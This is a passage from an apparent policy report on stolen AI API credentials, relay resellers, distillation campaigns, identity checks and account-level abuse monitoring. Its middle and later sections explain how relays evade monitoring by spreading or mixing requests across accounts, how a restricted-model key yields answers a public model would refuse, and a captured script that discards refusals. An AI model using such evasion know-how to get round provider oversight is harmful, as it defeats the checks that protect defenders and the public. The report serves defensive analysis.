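| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and managing their tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, although headlines often name the better-known DeepSeek first. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee that month, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

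In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the owner of the Qwen models, of running a larger campaign that used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than an ordinary user might send.

These reports are not evidence of credential theft, because Anthropic alleges that the accounts were opened under false pretences. That would mean no customer was billed for someone else's use. The reports do show that large companies will pay for answers from a model they aren't allowed to use, and that commercial proxy services can deliver millions of those answers. A relay service with stolen keys in its pool could sell to the same companies.

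Stolen keys could supply enough answers for distillation. In the theft that Google linked to the relay service Jet Night, one actor made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, over three times as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. If a call is roughly equivalent to an exchange, it would take about 32 thefts of that size to match the exchanges of all three companies. But the victim will question the bill from a theft that large, while 24,000 fraudulent accounts with modest use may last longer. Fraudulent accounts are probably the better choice for a patient company with money to spend.

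There is one sign that somebody tried distillation on stolen access, on a much smaller scale. One of the prompts Sysdig captured in 2024 requested a script that would make Claude 3 Opus generate conversations continuously, up to five at a time, and save them as text files. The script was to discard any conversation in which the model refused or mentioned AI. Sysdig presents it as an example of thieves using a model to improve their own tools. However, its file names include "uncurated" and what looks like an abbreviation of "synthetic" and "instruct", words people use for artificial training data. The person who asked for it may well have been a hobbyist who wanted to train a role-play model on Claude's writing.

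Resellers can also supply training data without any AI company ordering a distillation campaign. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, a newsletter on the national security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) draws on Qian's essay to argue that distillation is only an offshoot of a larger grey market, whose customers also include professors, students, hobbyists and smaller resellers. Transfer stations can sell records of these customers' conversations to Chinese developers.

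Uren concludes that the US government can do little about distillation unless it closes the whole market, which is profitable enough to adapt to most restrictions. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the government lifted at the end of June, would probably have worked, but only because they kept nearly everybody from using the models. Uren thinks penalties aimed at particular companies, such as those Anthropic has proposed for Alibaba, are more promising, but he doubts the government would risk its relations with China to impose them.

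The argument is a better explanation of where cheap access comes from than of the campaigns Anthropic described. Each of the three companies allegedly concentrated on particular skills, and records of whatever a station's customers asked would be a less efficient way to collect material on those skills. Both accounts could be true if the companies bought access from the same kinds of service that students and programmers use, and Anthropic did find that they used commercial proxies.

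The sale of records is also the most plausible way for stolen keys to contribute to a distilled model. If a relay uses stolen keys for some requests and sells all its records, the developer that buys them will train on some answers that a theft victim paid for, perhaps without knowing it. No published evidence shows how often this happens.

### Ordinary buyers and dangerous ones

The table grades the evidence for each use by how directly somebody observed it and whether it involved a stolen credential.

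| Use | Stolen credential? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | Yes | Strong that it was common in 2024, weak on its exact share |
| Access from a sanctioned country | Yes | Strong for one student, suggestive for others |
| Harmful images | Yes | Strong, though no court is known to have ruled on it |
| Hacking with MONST3R-AI | Yes, according to the seller | Weak, because it rests on an advertisement |
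| Hacking tools on open servers | No | Strong that people tried, but not about frontier models |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | No, fraudulent accounts | Detailed allegations by the company affected |
| Training data for a hobbyist | Probably | Weak, because it rests on one script |

One reading of this evidence is that people buy stolen access mostly because of its price. The typical buyer wants to write code, finish a university project or talk to a fictional character, and would use the official service if it were cheaper or available in their country. Sysdig's captures, Uren's list of customers and the 187 research papers that Zhang and colleagues found had used models bought through shadow APIs all support this. Even in the Storm-2139 complaint, three of the seven users seem to have made nothing objectionable. If this reading is right, the main harm is financial, and the provider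 would have accepted most of the stolen calls from a paying customer.

The other reading is that a few dangerous users can hide among these people. It is compatible with the first because it concerns the number of dangerous users, not their share. Suppose a relay had 3,500 customers, the figure in the anonymous email about Storm-2139, and one in a thousand wanted to break into other people's computers. Those three or four people would be too few to show up in a percentage but enough to do serious damage with a capable model. They would be hard to pick out because the relay mixes their requests with everyone else's.

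The first reading has better evidence, partly because role-players are much easier to observe than careful hackers. The lack of evidence about careful hackers therefore only weakly suggests that they are rare. It isn't evidence that they are common either, and the move towards downloadable models suggests that some of the most capable criminals prefer not to depend on a provider.

Hackers and people who want cheap help with their code are also connected in a way that matters to a provider deciding how much effort to put into stopping theft. Thousands of coding customers make it worthwhile to build gateways, collect keys and run customer support, which few people would do for three or four hackers. The same service is then available to anyone who can pay, including the hackers.

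## What theft does to know-your-customer checks

A relay sells to both hackers and hobbyists, so providers try to tell them apart by checking who customers are before giving them access. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened these checks since 2025. Stricter checks make it harder to open an account under a false identity, but they do much less to stop someone who has copied a real customer's key.

### The checks now in use

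Some rules concern where a customer is based and who owns it. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from a barred region through their ownership, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Beijing company, for example, can't be a customer, even if its staff never connect from China. Anthropic said it worried that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies might distil its models.

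Checks on individuals came later, and Okta dates Anthropic's to April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for ID in "a few use cases", such as when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. The person needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the images.

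In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before using its advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one willing person could have vouched for about four organisations a year. OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organisation in total. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so verification is required for further access but not for having an account.

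The strictest checks are for the cyber programmes. OpenAI says applicants for Daybreak may have to describe their organisation's security capabilities and planned defensive work. In August 2026, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. Since October 1, people who join as individuals have also needed a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. Organisations go through a separate process.

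In 2026 the US government added its own restrictions. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

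Anthropic did not say why it couldn't exclude foreign nationals alone, but the way companies use API keys would have been a serious obstacle. A rule about nationality requires information about each user, and most of a provider's checks examine only the organisation. One key may serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities, and their requests reach Anthropic with no record of who sent which. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and other software that called the two models, and to consider disabling them until they had confirmed that the access was lawful.

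### From a checked customer to an unknown user

The argument that theft defeats these checks has four steps:

1. The provider checks a customer's identity when the customer enrols or asks for more access.
2. Later requests contain a credential but no proof of who is sending them.
3. A thief can copy the credential.
4. The check therefore describes the customer of record, who may not be the person using the model.

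OpenAI sometimes checks users again after enrolment. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells existing users that the company occasionally asks for more information, such as a government ID, to confirm they are eligible. Individuals who lose Daybreak access because their account has no suitable hardware key must verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed some people from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply.

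Repeating the identity check does little about a stolen API key, because the victim is a real customer with real documents who would pass again, and the thief's copy of the key would keep working. A repeat check is more useful against an account with a borrowed identity, since the person who posed for the first selfie may not be available for a second. It could also stop a thief using a stolen session token, who would see the request for ID and be unable to meet it.

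Besides the credential, the provider can see the network address a request comes from and often what kind of software sent it. Okta reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, though it planned to remove the system because it had developed other methods. Clues like these can show that something is wrong, but they can't establish who is using the credential or who owns the company using it, and a relay can hide some of them. A request sent with an American firm's key through an American server can look the same whether it comes from the firm's own staff or from a company that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes.

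Some services rely on the customer to identify its staff. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that Microsoft's sign-in system, Entra ID, connects to the systems companies use to identify their employees. A company can then decide which employees may use a model. But Azure customers could also use plain API keys, and Storm-2139 stole keys of that kind.

Hardware security keys are the main exception to the claim that a thief can copy the credential, because the secret never leaves the device. OpenAI checks the device's model when the user registers it, and a passkey (a login secret that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the ID check, which connects a real person to an account, from the hardware key, which protects that account at later logins.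 Someone who has stolen the password still can't log in without the key. But if the victim has already logged in, malware may be able to copy the session token, unless the service ties the session to the victim's computer.

Programs that use the API don't log in this way. OpenAI tells Daybreak's API customers to use an ordinary key from an approved project. Its troubleshooting guide mentions a list of permitted network addresses only for GPT-6 Cyber. A key for a project with the older GPT-5.6 Cyber might therefore work from a thief's computer, unless the customer has set up its own list. A key that leaks from an organisation's default project gives a thief no special cyber access, because that project can't use Daybreak. Somebody has to create a separate project, and an owner of the organisation has to turn Daybreak on there.

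The argument is strong for ordinary API keys and weaker for accounts that people log in to with a hardware key. It is weakest for models that the provider serves only to approved addresses, or without any long-lived keys. In its terms for vetted customers, OpenAI seems to accept that an approved key may end up with someone else. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials and must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use.

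### Outsiders with access to restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could improve their security before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the plan, and then used the model regularly. The story's unnamed source supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

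The group got into Anthropic's Mythos model with the credentials of a member who worked for one of the company's outside contractors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group also had to guess where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's earlier practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no sign of the activity spreading further.

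This was probably insider misuse rather than theft, since the contractor's employee belonged to the group. It still bears on the enrolment argument, because anyone who had copied the same credentials could presumably have done the same. The guesswork also suggests that the contractor had no official access to Mythos and that the group found the model through a gap in permissions. If so, no check on the contractor's identity would have kept the group out, but limiting which models the contractor's account could reach might have.

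David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This is a fair criticism of vetting by organisation. Anthropic can examine 40 companies closely, but it has to rely on them to supervise their own staff and contractors. Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got in, China must have too. That doesn't follow, and he offered no evidence for it. According to the same unnamed source, the group didn't use the model for cybersecurity.

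Storm-2139 is a clearer case of theft defeating a check at enrolment, because the stolen keys belonged to customers Microsoft had approved. But those keys gave access to Microsoft's normal service, not to a model reserved for a few vetted users. METR's attacker also got an ordinary key, not one for an unreleased model. None of these three cases involves a stolen API key that gave access to a specially restricted model.

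According to Greenberg Traurig's advice on the June order, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and released Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. A thief would therefore have good reason to look for a Mythos 5 customer's credential. With it, the thief could get answers that Fable 5 would refuse to provide, without having to bypass the safeguards.

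### Whether stricter checks encourage theft

A relay operator can fill its pool with fraudulent accounts or stolen credentials. If identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, the operator may pay more for stolen credentials, and thieves may try harder to get them. Checks could also make a verified customer's account more valuable, since whoever steals it also gets its verified status. Some of the misuse that the checks keep out of fraudulent accounts would then move to accounts stolen from real customers.

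Google's data partly supports this idea. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that underground demand for credentials for Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin rose sharply in 2026, and that average prices more than doubled. Some infostealer operators have also begun looking for coding assistants' settings files, which may contain API keys. Google found that people running distillation campaigns against its models, some involving more than 100 million prompts, used compromised credentials as well as fraudulent accounts and proxies. Google's figures, as Mitchell reports them, don't show how much each kind of access contributed.

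There are two reasons to doubt that identity checks caused the rise in prices. Mitchell attributes the thefts to the high cost of premium models and computing power, and doesn't mention identity checks. Stolen accounts also became more useful during the year as models improved, which would have raised their price anyway.

Fraudulent accounts also remained easy to get. In July, three months after Anthropic's ID checks began, Okta found sellers offering discounts of 70–90%. Uren describes suppliers who forge identity documents and, when that fails, send agents to low-income countries to recruit people to complete the check in person. Kasada, which sells defences against fraud, says that false identities with $200 packages of documents pass most traditional checks, but it doesn't say whether those include Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

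Relay operators can also switch to unauthorised access that involves no theft when stolen keys become more expensive. Poison Claude uses promotional credit from AWS, which signs up those customers itself, so they don't necessarily go through Anthropic's own ID check. Other operators can share paid subscriptions or use the free allowance in a coding tool.

A single average price can't answer the question. Prices of stolen credentials rise when buyers want more of them, but also when fewer are for sale. Uren's newsletter of July 3 reports that police and security companies had just shut down StealC, an infostealer operation, which may have reduced supply. The average can also rise because sellers list more expensive subscriptions, even if the price of each type stays the same. The table lists patterns that would help distinguish the main explanations.

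| Price of stolen credentials | Number for sale | Price of fraudulent accounts | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises most at providers with new checks | Rises | Rises at the same providers | Checks are pushing buyers towards theft |
| Rises at all providers | Rises | Rises at all providers | Buyers want more access to AI |
| Rises | Falls | Rises a little | Thieves are finding fewer credentials, or providers are revoking them faster |

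Suppose the price of a stolen account rose from $20 to $50 at a provider that introduced ID checks, and from $20 to $40 for a similar account at one that didn't. Greater demand for AI could explain $20 of the first provider's increase, which leaves about $10 that the checks may have caused. A researcher would have to compare the same type of account before and after the change, and track sales as well as advertised prices. It would also help to know how much more verified accounts cost than unverified ones at the same provider.

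On current evidence, stricter checks may encourage some theft, but the effect is probably small while relay operators can still buy fraudulent accounts cheaply. It could grow if a provider made false identities very hard to use but still let customers rely on long-lived API keys, because operators would then have a stronger reason to buy stolen keys.

### What identity checks still achieve

Know-your-customer checks stop bulk registration much better than they stop theft. Okta studied an AI video company that offered a free trial and found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from only 251 network addresses. A criminal can't easily repeat a live selfie with a physical ID on that scale, even if one determined person can get through.

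Identity checks could also make small accounts unprofitable. If each of Poison Claude's accounts, which bring in at most $15, needed one of Kasada's $200 packages, the operator would lose at least $185 per account. By contrast, $25,000 of startup credit, resold at 5–15% of the official price, would bring in $1,250 to $3,750. That would easily pay for the documents, though a startup also has to apply for the credit. Identity checks therefore work best against people who need many small accounts, and less well against a few large frauds or a well-funded company willing to recruit people.

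Okta recommends that providers also require a passkey at sign-up, which would make it harder for bots to open accounts in bulk. It hasn't seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracks. Okta sells this technology, and criminals may have had little need to deal with passkeys so far.

When a verified customer's key is stolen, the provider can contact the customer, which can identify the requests it didn't make, replace the key and look for the leak. The customer has good reason to help because it faces the bill and may lose its access. If the account itself is fraudulent, the person behind the contact details may be the criminal, a paid stranger or nobody.

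Vetting also reduces the number of keys worth stealing for a particular purpose. Millions of ordinary keys might help someone write code cheaply, but only a few belong to projects with looser cyber safeguards. Providers can impose stricter conditions on so few customers, such as hardware keys and approved addresses, which would be impractical for every student with an API account. The drawback is that attackers know whom to target when a company announces its membership of a restricted programme. The attackers who tried to phish METR's staff in May may have wanted frontier access.

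### How long a restriction matters

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account, a key or an identity check. The gap between open models and a provider's best model therefore partly determines how much the provider gains by keeping someone out and how much it loses when a thief gets in.

According to Uren, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's distillation campaign would help Chinese companies reach the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. Some of those companies release their models for download. Anthropic was asking for penalties at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

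If open models keep catching up, a stolen key to a public frontier model gives a hacker only a temporary advantage in capability. A key to a restricted model could be worth more, because the provider may be holding back its most capable model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Even after open models catch up, hackers may still want stolen keys to save money, because the largest open models need expensive hardware.

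Even a short lead over attackers can be valuable to defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Restricting such a model gives software makers time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same help. The earlier someone steals access, the more of that lead they could lose, and the forum users had Mythos Preview from the first day.

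## What theft does to account-level abuse monitoring

A provider that mistakes a thief for a customer can still monitor the account's activity. This matters most for misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to play many of the people on them. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A longer record can reveal such a pattern, but providers keep that record by account. After a theft, it mixes the customer's requests with someone else's.

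### How providers use an account's history

Monitoring usually starts with automated checks on individual requests. Microsoft runs models that sort prompts and answers on its Azure platform into categories of harm and give each a severity level. It then looks for patterns in the results. Forty borderline questions in a week may lead to a review, even though one alone may mean little. If Microsoft finds signs of repeated abuse, it may have an AI model review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, which staff may then read. Microsoft can slow down or suspend the customer's account or entire cloud subscription.

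This kind of review depends on stored data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can include prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

Providers also try to link accounts controlled by the same people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts. In one cluster, the users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments that sounded like ordinary Americans, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI then found the comments on social media. Some investigations start with an outside tip. For example, WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian fraud ring described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

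Anthropic tries to trace the accounts behind relay services to a particular organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. If it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand identity documents and ban accounts that fail the check. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also shares its findings with governments and other companies when relevant. Google disables malicious Gemini accounts and works with law enforcement when appropriate, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

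Companies do catch people through account-level monitoring. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Neither number measures how much misuse the companies missed.

### Misuse under the victim's name

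Anthropic says that stolen AI credentials give criminals something to sell, free computing power, and "cover", because the provider attributes the activity to the credential's owner.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, which the hacktivist found in publicly available software packages and rotated between so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had breached at least 14. This is much stronger evidence of hacking with stolen keys than the advertisement for MONST3R-AI, because Anthropic could examine the activity itself.

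Anthropic also describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. An investigator who looked only at the account would have seen the attacks coming from the Anthropic customer whose key was stolen. As Kirk points out, stolen access makes it much harder to trace malicious activity to its real source. If the provider reports the activity to the police, the first person or company it can name is the key's owner.

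The customer can often clarify that someone else made the requests once the provider asks, but the provider may not ask for some time, because a company with years of ordinary use looks less suspicious than a new account. The customer's line of work can also seem to explain the thief's requests. For example, if the key belongs to a firm that tests other companies' security, a request for help breaking into a website may look like routine work.

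A ban can also hurt the victim more than the thief. If the provider suspends the organisation, its staff and products lose access to the model, while the thief loses only one key. Anthropic's report describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose tools switched automatically to a victim's AI keys as soon as they obtained them. Someone who operates this way can easily replace a key that stops working. The provider can limit the harm by disabling only the stolen key, but it first has to recognise the theft.

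Bans have a similar weakness against fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba's distillation campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. However, the banned accounts had no innocent owners. With stolen credentials, every mistaken suspension harms a real customer, which gives the provider a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

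### Many people in one account

A relay service sends many customers' requests through the same account. The provider may see Python code, a student's essay, a sexual role-play and an attempt to break into a server, all apparently from one user. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the gateway programs that relays use can hide individual patterns of use from safety monitoring.

The relay's operator knows which of the relay's customers sent each request but has no reason to tell the provider. Microsoft offers Azure customers a tool for finding abusive end users, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's safety identifiers because it relies on information that the Azure customer sends.

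Mixing also makes it harder to attribute activity to an organisation. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assumed that each account served one organisation would have wrongly attributed those requests to Alibaba.

A large corporate account can hide a thief in the same way, even without a relay. Suppose a company sends a million harmless requests a month, and the provider's filter wrongly flags one in 10,000. The account then gets about 100 false flags a month, and that number will often vary by ten or so by chance. If a thief uses the company's key for 1,000 harmful requests and the filter flags 1% of them, the monthly total rises to about 110, which wouldn't look unusual. To catch the thief, the provider would have to notice that the ten extra flags were more serious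 than the rest or came from a different place.

### One person in many accounts

A relay can also spread one customer's requests over many accounts. Suppose someone sends 1,000 harmful requests, each with a 0.01 probability of raising a flag. If they all go through one account, the probability of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996

If the relay spreads the same requests evenly over 200 accounts, each account carries five, and its probability of at least one flag is:

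1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

On average, about ten accounts (200 × 0.049) will be flagged. The provider is still almost certain to see at least one flag, because the total number of requests hasn't changed. But if it bans every flagged account, the relay keeps about 190 accounts, and the person behind the requests may not notice.

The damage is greater if the provider waits for several flags before it acts, which it might do to avoid punishing customers for a filter's mistakes. The table shows what happens if it waits for three. In the third row, the provider has sorted the accounts into ten groups of 20 but doesn't know that the groups belong together.

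| How the provider sees the 1,000 requests | Chance of at least one flag in each history | Chance that any history reaches three flags |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 99.996% | 99.7% |
| 200 separate accounts | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Ten linked groups of 20 accounts | 63% | 56% |
| All 200 accounts linked | 99.996% | 99.7% |

Spreading the requests across accounts cuts the chance of reaching three flags from near certainty to about one in 500. Linking all the accounts restores the original chance, and even partial linking restores more than half of it.

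These figures assume that every request has the same chance of raising a flag and that the results are independent, which is unlikely. If the filter misses one request, it will probably miss others with similar wording. In the extreme case, if all 1,000 requests are identical and the filter always gives the same result, the chance of any flag is only 1%, however many accounts the relay uses. The figures can also understate detection, because five related requests in a row may make the user's purpose clearer than any one of them. The example shows how much detection a provider can lose by treating accounts separately, but it doesn't estimate any provider's actual detection rate.

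Account-level monitoring also assumes that the provider can link the accounts an attacker uses, which is probably harder with stolen credentials than with fraudulent accounts. Fraudulent accounts may share a payment card, a type of email address or a sign-up date. The victims of theft are usually unrelated companies with accurate records, so the provider has to find the connection in the traffic, such as several customers' keys being used from the same network address or to send similar prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends using data about gateways' network infrastructure for this purpose.

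No single provider has the whole history of someone who uses several companies' models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic shared its findings on the dating apps with other AI labs because the network had used those labs' models to suggest replies and edit pictures.

### What the developer can see on a cloud platform

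Linking is harder when the developer doesn't hold the prompts. If a customer reaches a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company may do the monitoring instead. The table gives the companies' current terms, drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, and AWS's *Data retention*. In it, Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for hosted models, and Foundry is Microsoft's.

| Route | Who handles the prompts and answers | What they keep for safety purposes |
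|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Logs for up to 30 days by default |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | Microsoft | Samples for human review when it suspects abuse |
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | No content by default, but at least 30 days for Fable and Mythos |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | As for Anthropic's API |
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days for Fable; nothing for Claude Opus 4.8 |
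| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Fable and Mythos content, which stays in Google's environment |

Amazon and Google also offer versions of Claude that Anthropic manages, and these follow the same policy as Anthropic's own API. A company's choice of product can therefore determine whether Anthropic or the cloud company reads a thief's requests.

Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to prompts and answers from Foundry. AWS does not share Bedrock content with the models' developers either, and according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, developers cannot access the accounts where AWS runs their models. If a thief used one victim's Anthropic key and another victim's AWS credential, neither Anthropic nor AWS would have all of the thief's requests.

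Someone usually still monitors how a stolen credential is used. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS may use automated systems to find breaches of its own terms or the model developer's. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Fable, and AWS's staff carry it out. AWS also knows things that the developer doesn't, such as whether the same credential has just been used to search the victim's storage. But the developer knows more about how its model is misused and can compare a suspicious prompt with prompts from its other customers.

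This limitation affects a common kind of theft. The intruders in Sysdig's first published case used stolen cloud credentials to reach Claude on Amazon's service, as did many of the role-players whose prompts Sysdig later captured.

### Customers whose data nobody keeps

Zero data retention removes the request history that account-level monitoring relies on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately. They can still stop an obviously harmful request, but they can't connect it to earlier ones. Microsoft similarly warns that it may detect abuse less accurately for customers who have opted out of storage and human review.

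In June 2026, Anthropic changed its terms to keep prompts and answers from some models for at least 30 days by default on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this is because some misuse of these models becomes detectable only across many requests. The change applies to models that Anthropic designates as needing extra safeguards, so far the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. It doesn't affect older models or personal subscriptions, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. A thief using a session token stolen from a personal account may therefore leave a fuller record than one using a bank's API key.

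According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally understood the value of retaining data, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. Anthropic therefore designed a system that lets customers store the data on their own cloud infrastructure while Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse. One reason Anthropic gives for the system is that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The company is introducing the system in phases and, in the meantime, lets eligible customers use Fable without any data retention.

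OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI's terms now list it as an option alongside ordinary zero retention. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it must first notify the customer in writing.

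Anthropic's system sends warnings, including those about stolen or leaked credentials, straight to the customer. This works well against theft but less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. It may also make it harder to catch someone who spreads requests across several victims' accounts, because each victim's prompts are stored separately and each victim's staff see only their own warnings.

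### Signals that a theft creates

A thief also changes how an account behaves. Volume may jump, requests may come from a new country, and their content may suddenly shift from summarising contracts to scanning servers. The provider can compare this activity with the account's earlier behaviour, which is easiest when the account is old and its use has been regular. A fraudulent account has no such history, so in this respect theft gives the provider more evidence than a false identity does.

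Some signals come from the thief's equipment. Unit 42 connected many malicious requests to domains that hosted new-api, a common relay program, and published a list of network addresses. Other signals come from what intruders do before they use the model. AWS says its threat detection service can spot someone who logs in from a new location and then removes the safety settings the customer placed on a model.

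These signals are strongest against resellers. Unit 42 says relay services can generate tens of millions of calls a day, and even a small part of that traffic on a stolen key will look very different from the owner's normal use. The signals are weaker against someone who makes a few dozen requests a day on a large company's account. The French-speaking hacktivist kept going for a month, although Anthropic eventually found the campaign. Anthropic can only report on people it caught, so its report can't show how long the others last.

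Filters that check each request in real time provide a second defence. Anthropic applies them to all traffic, including traffic from customers whose data it doesn't keep. It says the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after the filters interfered, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic also found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos in the period its report covers. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because Fable 5 came out only in June and some misuse may have gone undetected. The operations it did find used other Claude models, which also had filters, yet the hacktivist got enough help from them to develop and debug a new way of breaking into websites.

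If the stolen key belongs to an approved security team, the filters and the account's history can both fail to catch misuse. The team's relaxed filter lets more through, and the thief's questions about breaking into computers don't stand out because the team asks similar ones every day. A new location or an unusual volume of requests could still expose the thief, and where Anthropic's cyber programme requires data retention, investigators could at least read the prompts.

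## What theft does to compute-based governance

Identity checks and abuse monitoring depend on accounts. Compute-based governance also covers chips, and a stolen credential can't hide thousands of chips running for months. How much theft matters depends on the policy. A government can impose extra duties on developers whose training runs pass a certain size, make cloud companies identify the customers who rent chips, or restrict who may use chips and models remotely.

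### Thresholds, customer records and remote access

Under a training threshold, a developer takes on legal duties when it uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier developers uses the same number, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses 10^25. These duties fall on the developer whichever cloud account it uses, so credential theft affects these rules only if somebody trains a model under another company's name.

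Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers, keep records, and report high-risk ones. The rules would apply above a threshold that the government could adjust, so that they cover frontier developers but spare most other customers. Heim and colleagues' *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines whether providers could also classify customers' workloads and measure how much computing power they use. These two measures hold up better against theft than identity checks do, because a provider can see that a job is large even when it has the wrong name for the customer.

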